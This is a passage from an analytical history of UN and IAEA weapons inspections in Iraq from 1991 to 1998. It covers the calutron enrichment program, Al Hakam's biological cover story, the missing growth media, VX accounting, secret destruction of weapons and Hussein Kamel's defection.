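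Most of these breakthroughs depended on help that the IAEA had lacked in the 1980s. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that American intelligence guided the early missions, and that some American and British inspectors had detailed instructions about what to look for and where. Iraq's concealment also helped, because trucks and newly dug holes were much easier to identify in overhead images than the purpose of a factory. The clue that inspectors found themselves, on the first visit, was the power supply at Tarmiya. They might have worked out the rest without the defector, but probably not within six weeks.

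### The centrifuges, and who else missed the calutrons

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iraq pursued them alongside the calutrons, and Western intelligence agencies followed that work for years. According to Kelley, the European press often discussed it. The IAEA had no centrifuge specialists on its staff, and virtually all the centrifuge inspectors came from outside the agency. Some arrived with the serial numbers of machines they knew suppliers had delivered.

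Iraq had bought materials for thousands of centrifuges from Western suppliers despite export controls. It claimed little success with them, but Davis and Kay suspected that it was still hiding a plant, because the machines it had handed over were much cruder than its imports would have allowed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), summarising IAEA reports in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, notes that Iraq kept lying about where it had developed the centrifuges even after the July declaration. Iraq released much more information about them only in 1995, after the man who had run the weapons program defected. The inspectors therefore took much longer to get a full account of the centrifuges than of the calutrons, even though governments had known about the centrifuges all along.

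The focus on centrifuges seems to have diverted attention from everything else. In 1992 the analysts David Albright and Mark Hibbs, whom Erkman and colleagues quote, wrote that Western agencies had concentrated on centrifuges and "missed the calutron effort completely". Davis and Kay blame the agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Even after inspectors began to find the evidence, some of these experts could hardly believe that Iraq had staked so much on such an unpromising method.

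Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, came fairly close to finding the program without knowing it. He visited Iraq in 1982 to check whether it was making bombs at its known facilities. He also took home a request from Jafar to borrow purified isotopes of elements other than uranium from Oak Ridge for an experiment. American officials refused because they did not want to be seen helping Iraq. Wilson later regretted this, since a scientist who reported to an intelligence agency could have accompanied the loan. André Gsponer, another physicist, has guessed with hindsight that Jafar really wanted a link with the laboratory that had run the wartime calutrons, a few of which still worked.

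Politics may also have made the agencies less curious. In the 1980s the United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran. A former head of IAEA safeguards complained that the Americans and British had caught Iraq trying to import precision timing devices, which made its aims clear, but never told the IAEA. Gsponer suspects that Western governments knew about the calutrons all along and kept quiet because the program would later give them a pretext for war. The bombing of Tarmiya is strong evidence against this, because a coalition that knew the plant's purpose is very unlikely to have left the first strike to a diverted plane with a few rockets.

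### The 1979 visit to CERN

Gsponer suspected long before the war that Iraq was interested in calutrons. In 1979 he worked at CERN on an experiment with a large and unusual magnet. By his account, an Iraqi engineer came that spring to ask Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist in charge of the magnet, how CERN had built it. The engineer said that Jafar, a former colleague of Freudenreich's, had sent him, and that he was interested in storing energy. Storing energy would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was not superconducting. When Freudenreich told him about the visit, Gsponer concluded that Iraq was thinking about enriching uranium.

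In 1980 Gsponer drafted a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one chapter he warned that new technology might revive electromagnetic enrichment, and mentioned that "Iraq recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets." Several scientists and disarmament researchers saw the draft. Gsponer then cut the chapter, partly to simplify the paper and partly because he feared for his and his former colleagues' safety. Saboteurs in France had recently blown up reactor parts made for Iraq, and someone had killed an Egyptian chemist who worked for the Iraqi program. The shortened paper, which dealt with accelerators and fusion, went to the heads of the conference delegations, and three journals rejected it.

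Governments therefore had no published warning about Iraq to ignore. Gsponer later acknowledged that none of his publications before the war explicitly mentioned Iraq. He continued to argue in the 1980s that new technologies could make enrichment easier to acquire. But he had come to think he might have exaggerated the episode, and the news of Iraq's calutrons in 1991 shocked him.

The visit almost certainly happened. Freudenreich confirmed it to a Geneva newspaper in 1995, although he thought it unimportant and said the engineer had received only published information. Gsponer co-wrote a 1995 report that describes a single visitor, but he wrote in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that Iraqi engineers approached Freudenreich repeatedly.

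The visit's connection to calutrons is less certain. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, said Gsponer had invented it and that the magnet's design was useless for calutrons, though his letter is largely a personal attack. Isaac Chavet, a friendlier critic who had built isotope separators in Israel, also doubted that the design could be easily adapted. Iraq did choose a different design, but an engineer may well study an option that his team later rejects. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told interviewers in 1999 that Iraq had obtained magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s for its electromagnetic program. That would support Gsponer, but Hamza is a poor witness because he exaggerated his own role and made false claims about Iraq's later weapons. Jafar dates Iraq's comparison of enrichment methods to 1981, two years after the visit.

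Gsponer's guess was probably right about Iraq's general interest, but one conversation about a magnet was weak evidence for a weapons program. Other warnings about the method did not depend on that conversation. Gsponer cites two American specialists, Paul Persiani and Robert Mozley, on unpublished US studies from the late 1970s, which concluded that a country with a secret weapons program could use calutrons to bring low-enriched uranium up to bomb grade. Mozley told Gsponer that Persiani had also warned about calutrons without success. Mozley doubted that anyone had conspired to silence either man and thought publishers were reluctant to accept new ideas from people who are not famous. Persiani's and Mozley's accounts appeared only after the war, so hindsight may have made them more definite. Still, at least a few people in the United States had considered the method Iraq would use, and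 their conclusion apparently never reached the analysts watching Iraq.

### How close Iraq was to having bomb material

The summary at the head of Davis and Kay's article puts Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The article gives no calculation, but a simple one gives a similar range. It assumes that Iraq kept adding one separator a month to the 8 it had, roughly its pace in 1990, that every machine worked as designed from its first day, and that a bomb needed 15 kg. Iraq would then have had enough after about 22 months if the full plant could make 30 kg a year, or about 34 months if it could make 15 kg.

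But the machines did not work as designed. Davis and Kay describe the performance of only one separator, whose beam was approaching two-thirds of its planned strength. Because its availability was also low, it produced less than a third of its planned output. If all the machines had stayed at that level, the same calculation would give roughly four to eight years.

Iraq would probably have done better than that. Its engineers were still improving the machines, and with 17 more in assembly, they may have been about to install them faster. The United Nations report found that Iraq could have made roughly enough uranium feed for the whole plant. But the untested second stage could have caused long delays. Iraq had also hoped to raise output several times over by starting with slightly enriched uranium. It told the IAEA that it had worked on chemical enrichment for this reason, but that work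 never got beyond the laboratory.

Other estimates vary widely. Ahmed Hashim, a consultant quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, thought Iraq might have exploded a weapon by 1993 or 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in July 1991 Iraq said it had made no significant quantity of enriched uranium at the bombed plant. On this point Iraq seems to have told the truth, since according to FAS the IAEA later found no sign that it had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material of any kind.

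Some Iraqi physicists were even more dismissive. Several told the Associated Press (2003) that an Iraqi bomb had never been a realistic hope, and one compared the work to "building sand castles". Imad Khadduri, another program scientist, wrote that the program's chief had grossly exaggerated to Saddam Hussein how much bomb material Iraq was producing. These men spoke after the American invasion, when Iraqi scientists had good reason to play down their past work. Khadduri's charge fits Tarmiya's tiny output, but the claim that the bomb was never realistic is harder to accept. Davis and Kay questioned the Iraqi engineers at length and found that they had solved the relevant problems at the prototype stage, although even they did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 separators work as planned.

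Iraq would therefore probably have needed at least eighteen months at Tarmiya, and three to five years seems more likely. It could have built a first bomb much faster with the highly enriched reactor fuel it planned to seize in its crash program, and inspectors already knew where that fuel was.

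## How inspectors misjudged the biological weapons plant at Al Hakam

Inspectors toured Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, in September 1991 and returned in each of the next three years, whereas they never entered the buildings at Tuwaitha where Iraq was enriching uranium. Several of them suspected what Al Hakam was for, but Iraq didn't admit it until July 1995.

Iraq started building Al Hakam in 1988, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, and made anthrax and botulinum toxin there before the Gulf War. The coalition never bombed the plant because it did not know about it. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Biological Warfare* (2004) that coalition aircraft did destroy an infant formula factory that planners had mistaken for a key biological weapons site.

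### The cover story

In April 1991 the Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its biological weapons, and Iraq replied that it had none. Saddam Hussein had approved a plan to present Al Hakam as a civilian plant that made a bacterial pesticide and an animal feed made from microbes (single-cell protein). Mahmud Bilal, a senior figure in the weapons program, later told the Iraq Survey Group that this was a "100% cover story". Staff scrubbed the plant and altered research papers. The scientists had to sign a document under which they faced execution if they told inspectors about production.

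Accounts differ on what Iraq first told the UN about Al Hakam. UNMOVIC's review, *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), says that in May 1991 Iraq described the site as a future producer of vaccines or single-cell protein. *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, Smithson's extended notes to a book based largely on interviews with inspectors, cites Iraqi letters of May and July 1991 that call it a repair shop for fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. Smithson's version is probably more exact because it cites dated letters, and Iraq may have made the protein claim slightly later.

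UNSCOM's first biological team went to Iraq in August 1991 and spent most of its time at Salman Pak, a military site near Baghdad. Iraq admitted to a small research program there, which it later said had employed ten people. Almost everyone on the team first heard of Al Hakam from Iraq's answers to a questionnaire. The second team reached the plant in September, about four months after Iraq had first mentioned it, and by then the staff had finished cleaning it.

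An Iraqi study found that Al Hakam could make only kilograms of single-cell protein, while the country supposedly needed 70 tonnes a year. Iraq therefore enlarged the site to make its story that the plant made animal feed more believable. This gave it a civilian excuse to expand a weapons plant while inspectors were visiting.

### What inspectors saw in September 1991

The second team noticed many features that did not fit an animal feed factory. The site had fortified bunkers and was surrounded by air defence guns. Its buildings stood far apart, whereas a company would normally put them close together so that staff could meet easily. Iraq had built it quickly and in secret, and some of the equipment came from other sites. The economic case for making feed there was also weak.

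But the Iraqis had explanations for most of this. They told later inspectors that every plant built in Iraq in the late 1980s had bunkers because of the war with Iran. They also said a refinery under construction nearby could supply raw material for the feed. The guns were old, and some of the emplacements were empty. Western inspectors also tended to find the security at Iraqi sites excessive, so heavy protection was weaker evidence of a weapons plant than it would have been in Europe.

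The team also found a store of growth media, the nutrient mixtures that laboratories use to grow microbes. This evidence would eventually expose the program, but the inspectors had no time to list it or to work out whether a feed plant would need it, and their report didn't mention it. Two months later Iraq declared that Al Hakam held no complex growth media, and UNSCOM had no inventory to check this against.

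The inspectors took several samples from the equipment and sent them to one laboratory, Porton Down, Britain's main chemical and biological defence establishment. It found no biological warfare agents. The result was probably correct, but it was weak evidence of what the plant had made before the staff scrubbed it.

A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose that, after the cleaning, each sample had a one in ten chance of picking up a detectable trace. The chance that all of n samples come back negative is then:

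0.9ⁿ

With five samples, inspectors would have a 59 percent chance of finding nothing at a plant that had made weapons. With 30 samples, the chance falls to 4 percent. But these figures assume that the samples are independent, and 30 swabs from the same scrubbed tanks are not. If the staff cleaned the tanks well, all 30 may come back negative. Samples from the plant's surroundings would have helped more, because the cleaners were less likely to have reached every spot there. UNMOVIC later concluded that negative samples "may easily lead to wrong conclusions" and that the inspected side can exploit them.

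The team recommended that the UN monitor Al Hakam and ban all human and animal pathogens there. Many inspectors thought Iraq might have intended the plant as the next stage of its weapons program, but they had no evidence that it had already made anything.

The inspectors made little progress in 1992. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, later said that the biological issue spent the whole year "on the back burner". His staff were busy with nuclear work, missiles and a huge stock of chemical weapons. When a biological team returned in March 1993, it found the animal house at Al Hakam almost empty and Iraqis drying waste from a brewery. David Franz, the team's leader, thought they were doing it only to look busy.

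### The wrong safety standard

The plant's poor safety measures also reassured inspectors. Western laboratories handle dangerous microbes under containment, which includes sealed cabinets and filtered air. Al Hakam had very little containment, so the inspectors assumed that nobody could make pathogens there without the workers falling ill.

According to UNMOVIC, these inspectors were among the best in their field, and their expertise contributed to the mistake. They applied the practices they knew from developed countries. They expected Iraq's program to be more advanced than it was, and to include agents that need more protection than those made at Al Hakam. Experts had made a similar mistake about calutrons. In both cases, the experts judged Iraq by what a competent Western organisation would do, but Iraq was willing to accept costs or risks that such an organisation would not.

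Ekeus, who led the inspectors, made the same assumption. He told Smithson that he had instructed his teams to look for safety equipment, saying that "if they found the biosafety facilities they would have found the bio program". Johan Santesson, a Swedish scientist he trusted, eventually told him that the Iraqis "don't know how to spell 'safety'" and did not care whether workers were contaminated.

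Missing containment is evidence against a weapons program only to the extent that a weapons plant would have had containment. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that Al Hakam is a weapons plant, and is sure that a feed plant would have no strong containment. If 95 of every 100 weapons plants would have it, finding none cuts the chance that Al Hakam is a weapons plant from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If only 20 of every 100 would have it, the chance falls only to 44 percent. The inspectors were in effect using the first figure. It may have been reasonable for Britain or the United States today, but they needed a figure for Iraq.

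Inspectors had some evidence that Iraq worked unsafely. In its 1991 draft report, the first biological team wrote that the Iraqis "had no concept of proper safety", judging by what inspectors had seen at a chemical weapons site. In 1993 Franz's team visited a veterinary vaccine plant where workers had apparently caught eye infections from the virus they handled. The old American weapons program had made anthrax in equipment that leaked, which should also have made inspectors cautious. David Kelly, the British scientist who led the first team, and a few others realised that Iraq could have worked unsafely too.

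Finding containment would have been much more informative than finding none, because a feed plant has no use for it. The United Nations (1995) later reported that Al Hakam's original design included costly air filters for the animal house. A supplier also said Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories, which Iraq denied. Inspectors were therefore right to treat safety features as a warning sign, but they should not have taken the lack of them as evidence that the plant was innocent.

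The reasoning had its greatest effect in 1994. A biological team began work in Baghdad on April 8 of that year as part of the preparations for permanent monitoring (United Nations, 1994). In *Saddam's Secrets* (1999), former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan recalls that the team's internal report ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam because the site lacked proper containment. The report also cleared three vaccine plants and concluded that UNSCOM now knew essentially everything about Iraq's biological activities. These conclusions infuriated some of the team's members, one of whom later told Smithson that the leaders had stopped inspectors from asking probing questions.

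Richard Spertzel, an American biologist who had joined UNSCOM that spring, described the report even more harshly in his 2002 testimony to the US Senate, *U.S. Policy in Iraq*. He said that a 1994 team had seen no need to monitor any site unless its equipment was attached to high-containment cabinets. By that standard, UNSCOM would have monitored no sites in Iraq. Trevan, however, says that the April report recommended further monitoring of the sites. They could both be right, because according to Smithson's notes, the final report exempted dual-use equipment outside high-containment facilities from tagging and monitoring. The team may have wanted inspectors to keep visiting the sites without tracking most of the equipment there.

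UNSCOM did not follow this advice. Within about six weeks it had another team in Iraq, which tagged 98 pieces of equipment at Al Hakam.

### Seventeen missing tons

In the summer of 1994, inspectors finally recorded the growth media in the warehouse at Al Hakam. Some labels named a medical department of the Ministry of Defence, and others named an import office called the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division. In November UNSCOM learned that this office belonged to the same ministry and was the sole buyer for the organisation behind the research at Salman Pak. Iraq said the office had bought the media for hospitals, which use small amounts to identify infections.

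That autumn UNSCOM reviewed everything it had on Iraq's biological work and tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth media, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. Nuclear inspectors use the same method for plutonium. Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of media through the import office in 1988. Inspectors could find about 22 tons, which left some 17 tons missing.

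By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg of such media a year. The 1988 purchase would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which buy media in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening. This shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, each enough to supply all of Iraq's hospitals for between six weeks and six months.

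Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said that it had sent the missing 17 tons of media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. The hospitals would have used no more than 400 kg in two years, so the rioters would have had to destroy more than 16 tons. By Iraq's account, none of it had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also did not resupply the looted hospitals, though it still had tons of the same media in good condition. UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a one-off mistake hard to believe. Iraq produced delivery documents but later had to admit that it had "recreated" them.

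Published figures for the growth media differ. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that Iraq imported 42 tons, of which 22 were found and 20 were missing. The 42 tons include all the media Iraq imported before 1991, whereas the 39 tons cover only what one office imported in 1988. Later purchases probably account for the extra three tons, though neither source states this explicitly.

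The figure for hospital use is less certain, because Iraq kept changing its declarations. A British export licence provides a rough outside check. According to Hansard (1998), in July 1997 Britain licensed the export of 1,671 kg of growth media for Iraqi hospital laboratories, more than eight times the yearly use Iraq had declared. Hospitals may have been restocking after years of sanctions, or Iraq's declared figure may have been too low. The table shows how long the missing media would have lasted at Iraq's declared rate of use and at a rate of one such shipment a year.

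| Count | Missing | Supply at 200 kg a year | Supply at 1,671 kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, one office's 1988 imports | 17 tons | 85 years | 10 years |
| The Trench, all imports before 1991 | 20 tons | 100 years | 12 years |

Even at the higher rate, hospitals would have taken at least twice the media's guaranteed life to use up the missing part alone. So the argument holds whichever tonnage is right, even without a precise figure for hospital use.

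Unlike the nuclear balances in Iraq, this one exposed a weapons program, mainly because UNSCOM could check Iraq's imports with foreign suppliers and governments. The gap was also far larger than any legitimate use, so the inspectors did not need precise measurements.

The balance could not show where the 17 tons had gone, so UNSCOM relied on other evidence about Al Hakam. Iraq had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter it bought for the plant, listing another site as the destination. Iraq now said Al Hakam was one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world, but it could produce no public announcement of the plant, and no foreign supplier had ever visited. Inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. By early 1995 UNSCOM had concluded that Al Hakam was a weapons plant, and it confronted Iraq in February.

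Iraq denied everything and in March submitted another declaration that mentioned only a small research program. In April the United Nations told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the missing materials to make biological weapons agents. On July 1, Iraq admitted that it had produced two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC credits the admission to the inspectors' evidence on growth media. Iraq also wanted sanctions lifted, and had said it would discuss the biological program only if it saw progress towards that. The evidence and the sanctions probably both mattered, but without the missing media Iraq would have had little reason to admit anything.

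UNSCOM suspected that Iraq then adjusted its new figures for agent production and media use until they accounted for the missing tons. Inspectors can use a material balance to show that a state's account is false, but once the state knows what total they expect, it can invent another account that matches it.

UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had researched agents for weapons after 1991, so the delay probably did not give Iraq more weapons. But it let Iraq keep its plant and its specialists together for four years, which was the purpose of the cover story.

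### Al Dawrah, and what UNMOVIC learned

The inspectors had worked out that Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant before Hussein Kamel, the minister who had overseen the program, defected in August 1995. But they had not discovered that Al Dawrah, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, had also made botulinum toxin. Iraq admitted this only after the defection.

A foreign company had built Al Dawrah as an ordinary vaccine plant around 1980. Iraq's weapons program took it over in autumn 1990 and left in January 1991, two days before the bombing started. Inspectors visited from September 1991 and recognised that the equipment could make biological agents. But Iraq had not changed the original design, so they concluded the plant was legitimate. They took no samples there until 1995. Inspectors also missed Iraq's similar use of another civilian site, an agricultural research centre at Fudaliyah.

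UNMOVIC wrote that even the most secretive program "cannot be hidden in its entirety from a comprehensive inspection regime". That was true of Iraq's program as a whole, but it offers little reassurance about individual plants such as Al Hakam and Al Dawrah. Al Hakam looked odd because Iraq had built it for weapons and then had to pretend otherwise. Most of what Iraq told inspectors about Al Dawrah was true, and the few months of weapons work it left out had required only minor changes to the plant.

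UNMOVIC recommended that inspection teams include specialists in whatever a site claims to make, as well as weapons experts. Someone who had run a single-cell protein factory could have judged whether Al Hakam's design, staff and budget made sense. Smithson's notes contain some evidence for this. An industrial biotechnology expert who joined later had to reclassify about 5 percent of the equipment listed at Al Hakam because earlier inspectors had confused fermenters with storage tanks. One team walked past stainless steel vessels painted to look like cheaper steel. But mixed teams would probably have made little difference at Al Dawrah, where a vaccine specialist would have found a real vaccine plant.

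Earlier sampling at Al Dawrah might have revealed Iraq's biological weapons work. When UN inspectors eventually tested the equipment there, they found traces of anthrax on two fermenters and a mobile tank that had survived for more than four years, although senior Iraqi officials denied ever making anthrax at the plant. Inspectors had previously sampled Al Hakam because it looked suspicious, but Iraq had cleaned it with particular care. They had not sampled Al Dawrah, which looked normal. UNMOVIC drew a related lesson from its investigation of the nerve agent VX, that inspectors should take samples early and routinely.

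UNMOVIC also wanted inspectors to sample more widely around a site, use more than one laboratory, and visit newly declared sites promptly, before the state had time to clean them. Inspectors on the first visits had collected facts and judged the site at the same time, and UNMOVIC thought the judgement should wait for a separate assessment of the whole program. It conceded that even extensive sampling at Al Hakam might have found little with the methods of 1991, so it advised keeping samples until better methods became available, although there were none from the first four years at Al Dawrah.

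## Concealment and destroyed evidence in Iraq, and the mistaken belief of 2003

The cover story at Al Hakam was part of a wider plan. In April 1991 a committee of senior Iraqi officials, including Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, decided to show UN inspectors some of Iraq's banned weapons and hide the rest. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden and, by its own account, made no record of it. Inspectors then spent years trying to work out what had been destroyed. When American and British forces invaded in March 2003, their governments were sure that Iraq still had banned weapons.

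### What Iraq declared, hid and destroyed

UNSCOM reconstructed Iraq's concealment plan from documents, interviews and aerial photographs, and described it in its closing report, *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (United Nations, 1999). Under the plan, Iraq would hand over mainly its least modern weapons, keep the equipment and technical papers it needed to restart production, understate its chemical weapons and deny having biological ones. Staff at Al Atheer, where Iraq was designing its nuclear weapon, had orders to remove evidence, take documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections.

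Figures that UNSCOM (1998) presented later show how much Iraq held back.

| Weapons | Declared in 1991 | Hidden | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational long-range missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all | 100% |

Iraq changed course at the end of June 1991, after inspectors photographed the truck convoy carrying its calutron parts. According to an UNSCOM briefing in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), a committee under Aziz decided that Iraq would admit to its nuclear program and secretly destroy many of its other hidden weapons. Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted down other items. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its weapons under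 international supervision, so destroying them in secret broke the ceasefire terms. Iraq admitted the secret destruction only in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated it had evidence of hidden weapons.

Iraq later told the Security Council that it had done all this "entirely unrecorded" because it had not expected to have to prove it. UNSCOM came to believe that Iraq had destroyed the weapons secretly, instead of handing them over, to keep inspectors from seeing how many it had and how advanced they were. Iraq also used the destruction as cover for keeping some things. An officer of the Special Republican Guard hid tools and parts for making missile engines at his villa until March 1992, although they had been on the list for destruction.

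Iraq then tampered with what was left. In April 1992 it showed inspectors the supposed remains of 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nose cones, which seemed a good match. Iraq later admitted that it had planted about 25 of the cones. Of the 45 warheads, 20 had been chemical and 25 biological, and in 1992 Iraq was still denying that it had any biological warheads.

Aerial photographs exposed some of these stories as false. Iraqi officials took UNSCOM's experts to places where Iraq had supposedly destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The experts marked the spots with crosses visible from the air, then compared them with pictures from that month, which showed that nobody had destroyed anything there. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991, after coaching its witnesses for six years to support the first version, according to another briefing published by the James Martin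 Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Iraq never gave a credible reason for the lie. Perhaps some officials were covering up a few months' delay, but the inspectors couldn't rule out something worse.

### VX, from laboratory research to 3.9 tonnes

The case of the nerve agent VX shows how these methods worked together. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only "laboratory research" on VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of its key precursors, the chemicals used to make it. Iraq had also acquired some 650 tonnes of other precursors. *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* recounts that inspectors needed several kinds of evidence to uncover this effort. They learned of the precursors from purchase records, confirmed the sales with suppliers, and found gaps in Iraq's account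 through interviews. The remaining evidence came from document searches, defectors and chemical samples.

Even then, they could not confirm the total. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) divides it into 2.4 tonnes from five production trials between late 1987 and May 1988, and 1.5 tonnes from 1990. Iraq said that both lots had decayed quickly and that it had disposed of them. Documents supported most of its account for 1988, but there were almost none for 1990. Iraq said it had destroyed the paperwork, and as proof it produced handwritten notes of oral orders to destroy any evidence of VX. Samples from the dump sites contained breakdown products of VX, which confirmed that Iraq had dumped VX there but did not show how much. Experts whom UNSCOM convened in February 1998 thought that Iraq could have made as much as 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, which is 13 to 26 times the declared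 amount. They were estimating Iraq's capacity and had no evidence that it had made that much.

Iraq also insisted that it had never put VX into weapons, apart from filling three bombs and a rocket for tests. In spring 1998 UNSCOM took fragments of the missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed in 1991 and sent them to a national laboratory, which found breakdown products of VX and traces of a stabiliser. Iraq disputed the results. Three laboratories then tested other fragments. All three found a compound left by decontamination, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX. Some experts thought this possible breakdown product could have come from a detergent.

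The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the fragments were different and Iraq could have filled some warheads and not others. The decontamination compound is probably the firmer finding, since three laboratories agreed on it. Iraq said the warheads had held only alcohols, which would not require decontamination. But the compound is poor evidence for VX in particular, because crews might have decontaminated warheads that had held something else. Inspectors first examined the destroyed warheads in 1992, and thorough sampling then might have given them a clearer answer.

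In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure how much VX it had poured into the ground. UNMOVIC doubted that the measurement would be accurate enough, and it also wanted to know whether the VX made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store. Iraq's usual wartime method made VX that lasted only one to eight weeks. UNMOVIC reasoned that Iraq would not have hidden a program it considered a failure, so either the program had worked better than Iraq claimed or Iraq wanted to be able to restart it. The second explanation fits what is now known about the plan of April 1991, under which Iraq hid nearly everything it thought it might need again. Even the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after Saddam Hussein's government could no longer obstruct it, reported that Iraq had not adequately accounted for its VX.

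### What Hussein Kamel's defection revealed

In the early summer of 1995 UNSCOM was fairly satisfied with Iraq's missile and chemical declarations. A UN summary of its June report, *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, said that Iraq had disposed of the essential parts of both programs and that the remaining doubts did not suggest deliberate concealment. According to the briefing in *Iraq Concealment*, UNSCOM also had an implicit deal with Iraq under which Aziz would reveal something about the biological program if the June report was positive enough.

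On August 8 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found about 150 crates of documents containing more than a million pages. But the selection was suspicious. Security officers had seized the farm some ten days earlier, and aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the inspectors came. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biological weapons, and none came from the Ministry of Defence.

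Iraq now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also turned out to have made more chemical weapons, and to be better at building its own missiles, than it had declared. Some of the deception had continued while inspectors were in the country. Iraq had secretly built a missile called the J-1 and flown it six times in early 1993, using a permitted missile project as cover. Staff removed the parts before inspectors arrived.

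Kamel himself, however, told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he met Ekeus and two other officials in Amman on August 22 and talked for about three hours. Asia Times (2003), which saw the transcript, quoted him as saying, "All weapons – biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He added that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles. His account deserved some weight because defectors usually gain by making their old government sound dangerous. But Kamel also said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and he may have wanted credit for it. In August 2002, more than six years after Kamel's death, the US vice president, Dick Cheney, cited his testimony as evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons program.

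UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It had to revise its favourable findings, because it had reached most of them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it wanted documents or physical evidence for every claim. It also re-examined the secret destruction of 1991 and began to investigate Iraq's concealment system.

The inspectors were right to revise their June report, which had been wrong about concealment, but it had correctly said that Iraq had disposed of most of its weapons. Although UNSCOM knew far more about Iraq's programs after August 1995, its suspicions about remaining weapons took it further from the truth. Saddam Hussein told party members in June 1995 that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). The inspectors had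 no access to that conversation and would have had little reason to believe him if they had.

### Who had to prove what

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council's resolutions required Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors to verify it. UNSCOM argued that reversing these duties would invite serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information. Iraq had also repeatedly said that documents no longer existed, but then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them.

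That argument is strong, but it left Iraq with no obvious way to satisfy the inspectors. UNMOVIC's retrospective chapter, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, describes how inspectors after 1995 increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left, which in many cases is "a mission impossible". A state can prove that it has destroyed a particular missile if it keeps the engine and the serial number, but it can't produce a document showing that there was never another missile. Iraq had made its position much worse by destroying the evidence that might have helped it.

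Iraq also had little incentive to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that its leaders were trapped because both new admissions and continued denial made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq* chronology, this removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate.

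Braut-Hegghammer also thinks that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials. According to the Belfer Center's notice for her seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Inspectors naturally took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Some officials may instead have been afraid to admit earlier lies, or may have been protecting the president's security rather than a weapons store.

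### From "unaccounted for" to "still exists"

By the time UNSCOM left in 1998, it had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It had also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". But gaps remained. Iraq said, for instance, that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. The inspectors could not assume the agent had degraded, because they had tested similar shells after seven years and found it still 94 to 97 percent pure.

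The largest gap emerged from a document that an inspector found at Iraqi air force headquarters in July 1998. It recorded the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it away, but team members had noted figures from it. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, later put the gap at 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

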